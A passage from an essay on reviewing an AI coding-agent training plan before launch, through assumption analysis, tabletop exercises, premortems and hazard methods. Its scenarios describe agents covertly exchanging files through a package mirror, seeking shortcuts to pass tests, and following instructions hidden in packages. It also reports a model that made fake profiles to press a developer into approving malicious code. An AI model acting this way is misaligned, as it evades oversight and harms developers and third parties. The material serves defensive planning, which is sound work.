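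The RAND team looked for assumptions by reading the Army's documents and then questioning the people who had written them. The two groups agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. The team published a sample of nine and judged in retrospect that only the implicit ones in that sample were arguably important. This is one case, described by the people who invented the method, but it is a good reason to spend time looking for implicit assumptions.

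For the coding agent, the organiser reads the plan, interviews its author and arrives at four assumptions:

| Assumption | Sign that it is failing | Action to keep it true | Action in case it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can download from the package mirror but can't upload to it | Any upload in the mirror's log | Security staff try to upload a file before the run | Give each environment its own copy of the mirror |
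| Every task has a solution that passes the hidden tests | No success on a task after 200 attempts | The contractor runs a known solution to every task | Remove unsolved tasks automatically |
| Somebody reads each flag soon enough to prevent harm | A flag that nobody has opened for an hour | Put a reviewer on call at all hours | Training pauses by itself if a flag waits too long |
| The head of the run is reachable and willing to stop it | No answer to a test call within 15 minutes | Name two deputies | Let the on-call security engineer pause the run without asking |

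Only the assumption about the mirror is close to the plan's wording. The assumption about solvable tasks comes from OpenAI's experience with agents that kept working on impossible tasks.

Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and, where possible, hard to fake. They were thinking of enemies who send false messages, but the same advice applies to a model. If the agent can't reach the machine that keeps the mirror's log, the log is better evidence of what the agent was doing than the agent's own written account.

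The organiser should not cut the list too early. The RAND team thought 2,000 assumptions were clearly too many, but wanted planners to involve the organisation's leaders in any decision to drop important ones. Dewar also suggests presenting the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. A fresh reader then tends to add something that seems obvious, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions were found this way.

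There is little evidence that the method prevents failures. Dewar admits that prevented surprises are difficult to measure, and offers examples instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturing company that its plans assumed continued economic growth. When the market fell, the company was less surprised than it might have been, but it had not fully considered the alternatives and was not well prepared. Dewar and colleagues had conceded earlier that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and proposed judging it by whether planners find it useful. This is a weak test, because planners can find a method useful even if it doesn't prevent failures.

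The Army was also planning for wars up to 30 years away and had little control over most of what it was assuming, whereas the developer can check the package mirror this week. Shaping actions are therefore much easier in the invented case, which is the main reason to expect the method to carry over reasonably well. This advantage doesn't extend to assumptions about how the trained agent will behave, which nobody can check yet.

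### Who should be in the room

Finding assumptions and imagining how they might fail call for different people. Dewar and colleagues considered knowledge of the organisation crucial for finding assumptions, but thought it almost better for outsiders to suggest the changes that could overturn them.

Training engineers know how the reward works and which shortcuts earlier models found. Without them, the group will worry about behaviour the scoring rules out and overlook behaviour it encourages. If no security engineer attends, people will probably accept the word "sealed" without questioning it. The evaluators, who design tests for the trained model, can point out which failures a later test would catch anyway. Without them, the others may assume a test exists when nobody has written one.

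A lawyer is also useful, though less obviously, because somebody has to know whether the contract obliges the contractor to report changes to the environments or to let the developer inspect them. Otherwise the group may settle on a remedy the developer has no right to use. The contractor's engineer is probably the only person who knows how the mirror is set up.

An outsider has no stake in the launch date and can ask questions that an employee would be embarrassed to ask. Developers already see some value in outside review, at least after an incident. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, like OpenAI, would work with METR on an outside review of its recent incidents. A developer could also invite such a reviewer before a training run, though it would have to let the reviewer read the plan.

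The group also needs someone with the power to stop the run. Without that person, a discussion of a night-time alert tends to end with "we would escalate it", and nobody learns what would happen next. But Grance and colleagues recommend that senior and operational staff first hold separate exercises, because their responsibilities differ, and then a joint one. A developer with three weeks left is unlikely to hold all three. The joint session is the one to keep, because the group is partly examining the gap between the engineer who sees the alert and the manager who can act on it. Engineers may hold back in front of a manager, which is one reason to have people write before they talk.

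The group should stay small so that each person has time to argue a point. HSToday's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that CISA's first AI exercise brought together more than 50 experts for four hours. Divided equally, that is less than five minutes of talking time per person, whereas ten people would have 24 minutes each. Five minutes may be enough for organisations to learn whom to call in an emergency, but an argument about a training reward needs longer.

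### Why the author shouldn't facilitate

The plan's author should attend the exercise and answer questions. Dewar and colleagues called it ideal to have both the plan's documents and its developers available, because the team could ask the developers directly what they had taken for granted. Authors also need help seeing their own assumptions. Dewar writes that planners were often amazed by the hidden assumptions his team found in their plans.

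The person who wrote the plan may be a poor choice to run the session, because the facilitator decides which concerns the group discusses further and which it drops. Someone who has spent months on a plan could easily hurry past its weak points without meaning to, and participants may soften their criticism if the person they are criticising is also calling on them to speak.

On the other hand, nobody knows the plan better than its author, and Grance and colleagues want the facilitator to be thoroughly familiar with it. But a colleague from another team can learn a plan in a few days, and CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) suggests that co-facilitators who know the local plans can help. The author can act like the observers in CISA's *Higher Education Active Threat CTEP Situation Manual* (2024), a template for exercises on attacks at universities. Observers don't take part directly,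 but they may ask relevant questions and supply expertise. None of these writers compares sessions run by authors with sessions run by others, so the advice rests on common sense about incentives.

### The scenario and its injects

The scenario gives the group a situation to think about, and it can be very short. Grance and colleagues found that participants given a long, detailed scenario often spend more time on its details than on the purpose of the exercise. The organiser of the invented exercise writes two sentences: "It is the first week of November, and training has begun as planned. Scores are rising faster than anyone expected."

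Participants then have to make decisions in response to injects. For exercises in which staff act out their duties, Grance and colleagues specify each inject's time, sender, recipient, delivery method and exact text. The Department of Homeland Security adds the response the organisers expect and the objective the inject serves. In a tabletop exercise the facilitator can read the message aloud, but the organiser should still know which assumption each inject is meant to challenge.

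| Time in the scenario | Sender and recipient | Message | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, day 3 | Contractor's engineer, by e-mail to the training team | "A file is missing from 120 tasks, so nothing can pass their tests. We'll fix it next week." | Keep these tasks, remove them or pause the run? |
| Saturday, day 6, 2:10 a.m. | Monitoring system, by automatic alert to the on-call security engineer | "Agents in 14 environments have uploaded files to the mirror. Agents in other environments have downloaded them." | Who may stop the run, and do they need permission? |
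| Tuesday, day 9 | Volunteer who maintains a public software project, by e-mail to the legal team | "An account I don't know keeps pressing me to accept its code. It mentioned your test environment." | Whom must the company tell, and can it keep the training done since Saturday? |

The volunteer's complaint resembles a real incident. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model created online profiles and used them to press a human developer to approve malicious code. The developer did not approve it.

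Participants sometimes refuse to accept an inject, an event the facilitator introduces during the exercise. FEMA's *Situation Manual* (2020), a template from the US emergency management agency, addresses this with a ground rule that the scenario is plausible and events occur as presented. An exercise on a model plan needs a looser rule, because an objection may reveal an assumption that should be checked. If an engineer objects that agents can't upload anything because the mirror is read-only, the facilitator should write that down for somebody to check, then ask her to suppose it is false.

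### Rules on candour and secrecy

The Department of Homeland Security advises reminding participants that they are making decisions in a no-fault environment, and Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to discuss blind spots without blame. A blame-free discussion is easier to promise in a fire exercise, where participants' mistakes affect only a simulated fire. In an exercise on a model plan, a participant may have written the weak part of the plan, or may have known about the problem for weeks and kept quiet.

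The organiser therefore needs more exact rules. The notes record what people said but not who said it, and managers may not use any of it in performance reviews. The one exception, which must be clear from the start, is that the security team must hear the same day if somebody reveals that a system already in use is unsafe.

Confidentiality is harder to arrange, because it can exclude the people who know most. The Department of Homeland Security tells exercise planners to work out early which security clearances they need. An AI developer has no ready-made clearance system for a contractor's engineer or an outside reviewer, and it may not want either to learn how it rewards its models.

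The developer could show the contractor's engineer only the lines about environments and the network, which would be enough for her to explain how the mirror works. But she also knows that some tasks have missing files. If she knew that the agent's whole score depends on the hidden tests, she might see why an agent stuck on a broken task would start looking for other ways to pass. That insight would be more valuable than her explanation of the mirror, so a confidentiality agreement that lets her read the full plan is worth some legal trouble. If the developer still excludes her, the notes should list the questions that nobody in the room could answer.

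### The session

Grance and colleagues suggest that an exercise last two to four hours for senior staff and two to eight for operational staff, so a four-hour exercise suits a mixed group. They recommend sending the material about a week ahead, since people forget what they read much earlier and may not have time to read what arrives later.

| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Facilitator explains the rules; each person privately writes down whether the run should start on 2 November |
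| 9:10 | Author explains the plan and answers questions of fact |
| 9:30 | Each person writes down, alone, how the run might fail |
| 9:45 | Group corrects the list of assumptions and adds to it |
| 10:20 | Inject: the missing file |
| 10:45 | Break |
| 11:00 | Inject: the uploads to the mirror |
| 11:40 | Inject: the volunteer's complaint |
| 12:05 | Group drafts its findings |
| 12:35 | Debrief; each person answers the 9:00 question again |
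| 13:00 | End |

The facilitator seats people away from their own teams, as Grance and colleagues advise, to encourage independent thinking. A separate note-taker writes everything down so that the facilitator can listen properly.

Suppose the facilitator reads out the Saturday alert. The security engineer says she would call the head of the run because she doesn't think she's allowed to stop training. The head of the run had always thought she was, and adds that he turns his phone off at night. Somebody asks how the agents uploaded anything. The author explains that the contractor described the mirror as read-only in March, and that nobody at the company has tested this. In about ten minutes, the discussion has weakened three of the plan's four assumptions, including the one that flags would be read in time, because the training team wouldn't have looked until Monday.

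### Findings and debrief

The note-taker's page might now read "mirror could be a security risk" and "unclear who stops the run". Both notes are true, but nobody could act on them, because neither gives a cause or points to a line of the plan. The group writes the full findings together while the people who raised each point can still correct the wording:

> Finding 1. Agents in separate environments could exchange files through the package mirror if it accepts uploads. The company has relied on the contractor's description and never checked whether it does. This affects the network line. A security engineer can check this in about an hour.

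> **Finding 2.** Agents could misbehave from Friday evening until Monday morning without anybody stopping them. Staff review flags only on working days, and only the head of the run may pause training. The plan names no deputy and doesn't define "serious problems". The finding affects the monitoring and stopping lines.

Neither finding is a prediction that the agents will misbehave, and neither includes a remedy. People with authority over the run choose and enforce remedies separately.

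The debrief takes place immediately after the exercise. Grance and colleagues recommend that the facilitator ask what the participants did well, where they need training and which parts of the plan need updating. Only the question about the plan is much use in this kind of exercise. It is more useful to also ask whether anyone thinks a finding is wrong, which failure the group didn't get to, and who else should have been in the room. The plan's author can use this time to correct factual errors.

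Many organisers also hand out a feedback form. FEMA's sample form asks participants to rate eight general statements about preparedness, but DomPrep, a trade journal for emergency planners, points out that none is tied to the exercise's objectives, so the answers may not show whether the exercise worked.

The question about 2 November, asked at nine o'clock and again at the end, serves the purpose better. If eight of ten people say in the morning that they would start the run and only three still say so by lunchtime, the head of the run has a definite change to consider. The change doesn't prove that the people who switched are right, because a persuasive colleague can also talk a group into worrying about nothing.

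## Getting a group to say what could go wrong

The timetable for the coding-agent exercise gives participants 15 minutes to write alone before they discuss how the run might fail. People may keep their criticism to themselves if the facilitator skips this step to save time and asks the whole room instead. McDermott (2023) describes a workshop led by Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions on the job. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and then asked for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events and explained them away. A security engineer who sees a strange line in a model plan may likewise assume its author had a good reason for it.

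Silence is only part of the trouble. Groups also do badly when everyone is willing to talk.

### Waiting to speak

Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming, claimed in 1957 that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Researchers test this claim by comparing a group that talks with a "nominal group", the same number of people working separately, whose lists are pooled with each idea counted only once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

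Diehl and Stroebe then ran four experiments of their own. In the first, 48 German schoolboys had 15 minutes to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign workers. Some expected the experimenters to assess each boy's ideas separately, and others expected them to assess four boys' ideas together. The table gives the average number of different ideas per four boys, and how many of those counted as good based on the raters' scores.

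| What the boys expected | Four talking together | Four working alone, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Individual assessment | 32 ideas, 3 good | 84 ideas, 13 good |
| Collective assessment | 24 ideas, 2 good | 65 ideas, 6 good |

The boys worked harder when they expected to be assessed individually, so some of them had probably been leaving the effort to others. But this expectation made much less difference than whether they talked or worked alone.

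The fourth experiment identified waiting for a turn to speak as the main cause. Sixty psychology students suggested ways to reduce unemployment, some face to face and others in separate rooms. Some of the separate rooms had lights that showed when other group members were speaking, and students there could talk only when all the lights were off. These groups produced an average of 38 ideas if members could hear one another and 46 if they couldn't. Face-to-face groups produced 56. Groups told to ignore the lights produced 103, almost the same as the 106 from students working alone without lights.

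Having to wait for a turn therefore roughly halved the number of ideas, even when people couldn't hear each other. The face-to-face groups hadn't run out of time, since they talked for only 73% of it. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait, which may stop them from developing new ones. Almost three decades later, *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) still named turn-taking as the major cause of the loss. *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Mullen, Johnson and Salas, 1991) combined earlier studies and found that groups lost more when they were larger, when an experimenter was present, and when people spoke their ideas into a tape recorder instead of writing them down. A tabletop exercise with ten people would probably lose more than one with four.

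These students were proposing solutions to social problems, not looking for faults in a technical plan. Waiting probably interrupts thought on either task, but the loss may differ in size. A five-line plan has fewer faults than unemployment has possible remedies, so people working alone would duplicate each other more often.

### Deferring to people who seem to know more

Fear of being judged also makes people offer fewer ideas. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, students worked alone. On one of the questions, how to improve life in the suburbs, they averaged 63 ideas under ordinary conditions but 31 when they believed judges were rating them from behind a one-way mirror. Diehl and Stroebe still thought this fear explained little of the gap between groups and people working alone, because letting group members overhear each other made little difference once they had to take turns.

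Their students were all peers, however, and had been told not to criticise. An employee who questions a senior colleague's plan has more to lose. The closest evidence is a 1969 experiment by Collaros and Anderson, which Diehl and Stroebe describe. Groups produced the fewest ideas when each member believed that all the others had been in such groups before, and members who thought they were among experts felt more reluctant to offer ideas. We can reasonably infer that rank would have a similar effect, though Collaros and Anderson varied only supposed expertise.

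### Facts that only one person knows

An organiser invites a lawyer, a security engineer and a contractor because each knows things the others don't, but these are the things they are least likely to mention in discussion.

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight attractive features, while B and C had four each. When every member had read all the information, 15 of 18 groups chose A.

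In the other 38 groups, each member read about all four of A's drawbacks but only two of the eight attractive features. The members had read about different pairs, so together they still had all the information. Only seven of these groups chose A, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that the others might have different information. Discussion sometimes made the mistake more common. In groups where the incomplete information favoured B, 61% of members supported B before the discussion and 75% did afterwards.

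Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people know a fact, the likelier it is that somebody mentions it. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a probability *q* of bringing it up, independently of the others. If *n* people know it, the chance that the group hears it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose *q*, the chance that a person who knows a fact will mention it, is 0.3 (an invented value). A group of ten will then hear a fact that everybody knows 97% of the time, but will hear a fact known to only one person 30% of the time. The real gap can be wider, because people also tend to remember and mention facts that support what they already want. A contractor's engineer who hopes the run will start on time has one more reason not to mention the missing files.

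*Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) reports a study in which groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on facts that everyone had, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed facts that only one member had.

Stasser and Titus deliberately distributed their facts to mislead people, and chance would seldom do so as thoroughly. An exercise on a model plan is also easier in one respect. Their groups had to put together eight attractive features before A looked best, whereas a single fact, such as a package mirror being writable, can overturn an assumption in a plan, provided someone mentions it.

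According to *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog summary of a 2004 research review, asking people beforehand to recall what they know appears to help groups share information, and groups whose members disagree share more. Stasser and Titus also expected disagreement to help, but when they split their groups' initial support between candidates B and C, the groups were no better at discovering that A was the best candidate.

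How well group members know each other can also matter. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups clues about a crime. Groups of strangers were best at naming the culprit when everyone had the same clues, but when members held different clues, groups of acquaintances and groups of two acquaintances and a stranger did best. This modestly supports adding an outsider to a group of colleagues rather than using only outsiders.

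### Klein's premortem

A premortem makes criticism the task, so a participant who names a weakness is doing what the leader asked. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the procedure that Klein published in 2007:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally leave out for the sake of politeness or office politics.
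4. The project manager reads out one reason, then each of the others does the same, and they keep going round until somebody has recorded every reason.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

McDermott first took part in a premortem about twenty years before the workshop. She felt pressure to say something insightful and show that she belonged, and she remembers that the method got everyone talking. In an ordinary meeting, the same wish to belong can keep a newcomer quiet.

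Klein's own examples involve facts that hadn't come up in discussion. One project was developing algorithms for military staff who planned air campaigns. During the premortem, a previously silent team member pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers had a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention, and the team adopted it. In another organisation, nobody had mentioned an approaching corporate review during a 90-minute meeting to launch a research project. The premortem revealed that the team wouldn't have time to prepare its business case for the review, and the project manager changed the plan. Both stories come from the method's inventor, and neither has a comparison group.

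When the plan is for an AI model, the facilitator can announce the failure, since the plan's author shouldn't run the session. Klein's rule that the project manager reads first is worth keeping, with the author in that role, because an author who admits a weakness makes it easier for others to do so. The others will already have written their lists, so they can't simply adjust them to match the author's.

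### What the 30% figure measured

In his 2007 article *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein wrote that people become 30% better at correctly identifying the causes of an outcome if they imagine it has already happened. People who recommend premortems often repeat this figure. Klein's source was *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington.

Collins points out that Mitchell and her colleagues measured how many reasons people gave for an event. People who imagined that the event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the study can't show that people identified causes more correctly. With a 30% gain, a group that would have listed ten causes would list thirteen, but the three extra causes could all be wrong.

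In the study, whether the researchers described the outcome as certain mattered more than whether they placed it in the past or the future. A facilitator should therefore say that the run has failed, rather than "suppose the run runs into difficulties".

### Trials of the premortem

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins tested the premortem in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* (2010). They gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and divided them into five groups, which did a premortem, wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or served as a control. Collins reports that the premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. After the students proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

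The comparison with listing only cons is the most informative. Both groups were thinking about weaknesses, so it suggests that assuming the failure has already happened has an additional effect. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the experiment could not show how well the plan would have worked. The recovery in confidence is also a little worrying, because a team could frighten itself, write down remedies and leave reassured before anybody has checked whether the remedies work.

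In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) repeated the test with 53 students and a university's plan for responding to a security breach, which gave people five days to change their e-mail passwords. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who imagined that it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, the researchers expected groups to lose more confidence than individuals, but found no significant difference. They concluded that group work hadn't hurt the evaluation, but with so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. The researchers also wrote that the method led to better idea generation, but they reported only ratings of confidence and understanding.

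The trial most relevant to an AI developer is *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, trained teams of four to six in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave them a historical case, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. Senior academics then scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

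According to Collins, the premortem teams identified significantly more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also better at naming the serious risks that the people in the historical case had missed. This is the first measure here that involves failures, and the participants resembled the people who would attack a model plan. But 101 participants would have formed only about 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on a single problem. If the teams followed Klein's steps, they both wrote silently and assumed the plan had failed, so the comparison with brainstorming can't show how much each contributed.

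Other results are less encouraging. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made them more likely to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Participants who had done a premortem were no more likely than others to act when given a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing research or revising a prediction.

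A training engineer might similarly blame an imagined failure on a careless contractor and overlook her own choice of reward. Working in a group offers some protection, because a colleague may be directly responsible for what the engineer can't control. The facilitator can also ask everyone to write down at least one cause that lies in their own part of the plan, a sensible precaution that Gandhi and colleagues did not test.

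*Insightful or Wishful* (2010) compares lawyers' estimates of their chances of reaching a stated goal in real cases with the eventual results. The lawyers were overconfident overall, and those with more experience were no better calibrated, meaning their estimates matched the results no more closely. Some lawyers first listed reasons they might fail, but this did not improve their calibration either. This was not a premortem, in which they would have imagined that they had already failed. Still, the study suggests that experienced professionals can write down good objections without changing their minds.

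### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A facilitator who expects the group to hold back criticism can appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the plan whatever they think of it. In *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate had criticised a proposal than when they relied on an expert's unchallenged recommendation.

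*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of the devil's advocate with a person who sincerely held the minority view. The sincere dissenter stimulated the other members' thinking more than any of the three. One plausible explanation is that people take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker has to make it. An appointed critic can also stop when the discussion becomes uncomfortable, because they have already done what the facilitator asked.

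The two results are consistent, because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, while Nemeth and her colleagues compared it with sincere criticism. An organiser should therefore look first for people who already doubt the plan. In the coding-agent case, she could ask in September who had argued against using the contractor's environments, and invite them. If she finds nobody, a devil's advocate is better than no critic. She can make the role less artificial by letting the advocate read the plan early and choose the objection they find most convincing.

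One doubter may not be enough. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, seven groups identified the best candidate despite their incomplete information, and all seven had at least two members who favoured that candidate from the start. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, but it suggests inviting two sceptics if possible, preferably with different worries. A sincere sceptic who has opposed a project for months may have stopped listening to answers, so the facilitator still has to ask what evidence would change that person's mind.

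Assigning roles may also bring out information. Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, in *Information sampling and group decision making*, compared unstructured discussion with a procedure in which members argued for the different options. The groups with advocates discussed more of the facts that everyone knew and more of those that only one member knew. A facilitator could similarly ask one person to argue for delaying the run and another to argue for starting it with changes.

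### Write, pool, discuss, rank

These results support a sequence of steps for naming failures in a session that closely resembles the nominal group technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven described in 1971 as a way for groups to identify problems when planning programmes.

| Step | What happens | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent writing | The facilitator announces that the run has failed, and each person lists causes alone | Tested, mostly on students, for the number of ideas and for confidence |
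| Pooling | The group records every cause before anyone argues about it | Partly tested, because in the experiments the researchers did the pooling |
| Discussion | People add facts, question causes and work out which line of the plan each affects | Inferred from how groups handle information |
| Private ranking | Each person scores the causes alone, and the facilitator shows all the scores | Inferred |

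The writing step has the best support. Diehl and Stroebe recommended that people develop ideas alone and then evaluate them as a group, although their experiments tested only the first part. In their third experiment, people who worked alone and expected to be assessed individually produced 102 ideas per four people, but only 66 when the experimenters also made them worry about being judged. This suggests that a facilitator can tell people she will collect everyone's list but nobody will grade what is on it.

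Pooling the lists keeps an early objection from ruling out a strange cause of failure. It also puts facts that only one person knows up on the wall, so nobody has to remember to mention them. If junior staff seem wary, the facilitator can collect the lists and read them out without names, but then she can't ask a writer what he meant unless he identifies himself.

The reason to rank in private is Stasser and Titus's finding that the most popular opinion at the start nearly always won. A show of hands would let people see what others favored before they had made up their own minds. But averaging private scores can also hide a good warning. Suppose nine people give a cause one point out of five, and the contractor's engineer, who knows about the missing files, gives it five. The average is 1.4, which would put the cause near the bottom of the list. The facilitator should show the individual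 scores and ask for the reason behind any that are far from the rest.

Ranking can also discard the causes that made the exercise worthwhile. Stroebe and colleagues found that people choosing among ideas prefer feasible ones to original ones. That preference is reasonable for solutions, but a group that applied it to failures would pick familiar problems and leave out unusual ones, such as agents passing messages through a package mirror. It is safer to score each cause's likelihood separately from the harm it would do, and to keep the full list after the session.

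Most participants in these experiments were students, and most of the plans concerned ordinary matters such as passwords or an epidemic. The researchers generally counted ideas or measured confidence. The torpedo trial and the study of lawyers came closer to real failures, but they support different conclusions. Silent writing takes only fifteen minutes, so a developer can reasonably adopt it on this evidence. But a long list of causes or a drop in the group's confidence is weak evidence that anyone has found the failure that would actually have occurred.

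## Searching a design for hazards step by step

When a group lists causes of failure from memory, the list doesn't show which parts of the plan nobody thought about. A hazard analysis reduces this problem by systematically searching a design for conditions that could lead to harm. The analysts divide the design into items and fill in a table by asking the same questions about each one, so a blank row shows where they haven't looked yet.

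Engineers have several methods for searching a design step by step, which differ mainly in what they examine. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers check each part; in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), each intended function; in the security method STRIDE, each place that data passes through; and in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), each command. All four methods need some description of the design and usually produce a table. Engineers developed them for systems such as chemical plants, aircraft and ordinary software, so using them on a plan for an AI model takes some adjustment.

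### Parts that fail

An analyst who uses FMEA starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, what would cause the failure, how the failure would affect the rest of the system, and what would reveal it. In the common version, each failure mode also gets three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (S), for how often it is likely to occur (O) and for how hard it is to detect (D). Their product is the risk priority number:

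RPN = S × O × D

The output is a worksheet sorted by this number, with the failures to fix first at the top. Two rows for the coding-agent plan might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part and failure mode | Effect | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The package mirror accepts uploads | Agents exchange files and may reach outside computers | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| A task lacks a file | No agent can solve it, so computing time goes to waste | 3 | 8 | 4 | 96 |

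The missing file ranks highest, which seems wrong. The scores are ordinal: they put levels in order but don't measure the distance between them. Level 9 is worse than level 3 but not necessarily three times as bad, and multiplying the scores treats it as if it were. If the company kept the same ten severity levels in the same order but numbered them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 16, the mirror's severity would be 13 and its RPN would be 104. It would move to the top even though nobody had learned anything new about either failure.

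The product also hides the individual scores. A nuisance with a severity of 2, an occurrence of 9 and a detection score of 4 gets 72, the same as the mirror. It is better to keep the three scores separate and look at severity first. For a new model, the occurrence score is also mostly guesswork, because there are no failure records to base it on.

Even with perfect scores, an analyst who takes one part at a time can also easily miss how failures combine. The worksheet rates the missing file as a waste of computing time, which is right if everything else works. But an agent that can't solve its task has a reason to look for another way to pass, and a mirror that accepts uploads may give it one. Together, the two failures are much more dangerous than either row suggests.

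### Guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. It starts with a description of the process and what each section is intended to do. A leader takes a team through the description section by section and reads out a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than". The team combines each word with the intended function to get a deviation, then looks for its causes, its consequences and anything that would prevent it. The team records the deviations in a table, with follow-up actions for those that lack a good safeguard.

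In the coding-agent plan, the intended function of the mirror is that agents download software packages from it.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No | The mirror doesn't respond | Tasks that need a package become impossible |
| More | Thousands of agents download at once | The mirror fails for every container |
| Reverse | Agents upload to the mirror | Agents in separate containers exchange files |
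| As well as | A package also contains written instructions | An agent follows a stranger's orders |
| Other than | The mirror forwards requests to the public internet | Agents reach outside computers |

"Reverse" leads almost directly to the uploads that the group in the invented exercise found through discussion. This success is easy because anyone filling in the table here already knows the answer, but the word would prompt the same question in a group that had never heard of the problem. "As well as" raises a new possibility, that text inside a downloaded package could influence the agent.

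The guide words help people find departures from the intended design, but they help less when that design is flawed. For example, if the training team reviews flags each working morning, as planned, there is no deviation to discuss, even though flags go unread all weekend.

### Data flows and attackers

Security engineers call their version of this work threat modelling. Yskout, Heyman and colleagues (2020), in *Threat modeling*, summarise it in four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job? STRIDE, which Microsoft developed, is mainly a way to answer what can go wrong. Its name comes from six kinds of threat:

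- Spoofing: pretending to be another user or program.
- Tampering: changing data or software without permission.
- Repudiation: being able to deny having done something.
- Information disclosure: obtaining private information.
- Denial of service: making something unavailable to the people who need it.
- Elevation of privilege: gaining access rights one shouldn't have.

The analyst begins by drawing a data flow diagram and listing the security assumptions. The diagram shows outside users, programs that process data, places that store data, and the flows between them. A program is open to all six types of threat, a flow or a store is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service, and an outside user is open to spoofing and repudiation. For each combination of element and threat, the analyst goes through a catalogue of more specific threats, discards those that the assumptions rule out,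 and writes up the rest.

STRIDE assumes an attacker, and that assumption suits an AI agent even if the analyst doesn't believe the agent is malicious. The analyst only has to assume that the agent might use any route it can reach. But the diagram has to show the agent in the right place. If the analyst draws it as an outside user, the table covers only who could impersonate it and whether it could deny its actions. To find what the agent could do to the mirror, the analyst also has to include the mirror and the flow leading to it.

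*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, has the best available numbers on how much STRIDE users find. In the study, 57 final-year master's students in computer science analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers. In the first two years, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures and a four-hour lab session, then about ten days to finish at home. Two security experts checked the results.

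| | Average per team |
|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 |
| Overlooked threats | 38.7 |
| Precision (share of reported threats that were correct) | 81% |
| Recall (share of applicable threats that the team found) | 36% |
| Working time, all members together | 25.1 hours |

The teams were usually right about what they reported but overlooked almost two-thirds of what they should have found. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with some security measures in place. Their results were similar, with 76% precision and 31% recall, although four teams is a very small sample.

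Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60, and teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more. The students considered the method fairly easy, and the researchers' impression was that they had no idea how much they were missing. A completed table can therefore make people overconfident. As a precaution, two people can search the same diagram separately and compare their results before the exercise, much as a nominal group pools its members' lists.

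The 36% recall measures how thoroughly the students used STRIDE's own catalogue, because Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the catalogue and applied to the system. Missing a real danger outside the catalogue would not have lowered anyone's score. The study also had no group working without STRIDE, so it can't show whether the method works better than listing threats from memory.

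However, there is a hint that the analysis helped the four teams in the third year, who wrote security requirements both before and after it. Beforehand, they assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they thought of proving the system's identity to its customers, ending sessions after a time limit, and watching for people guessing passwords. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary, and the teams also knew the system better by then.

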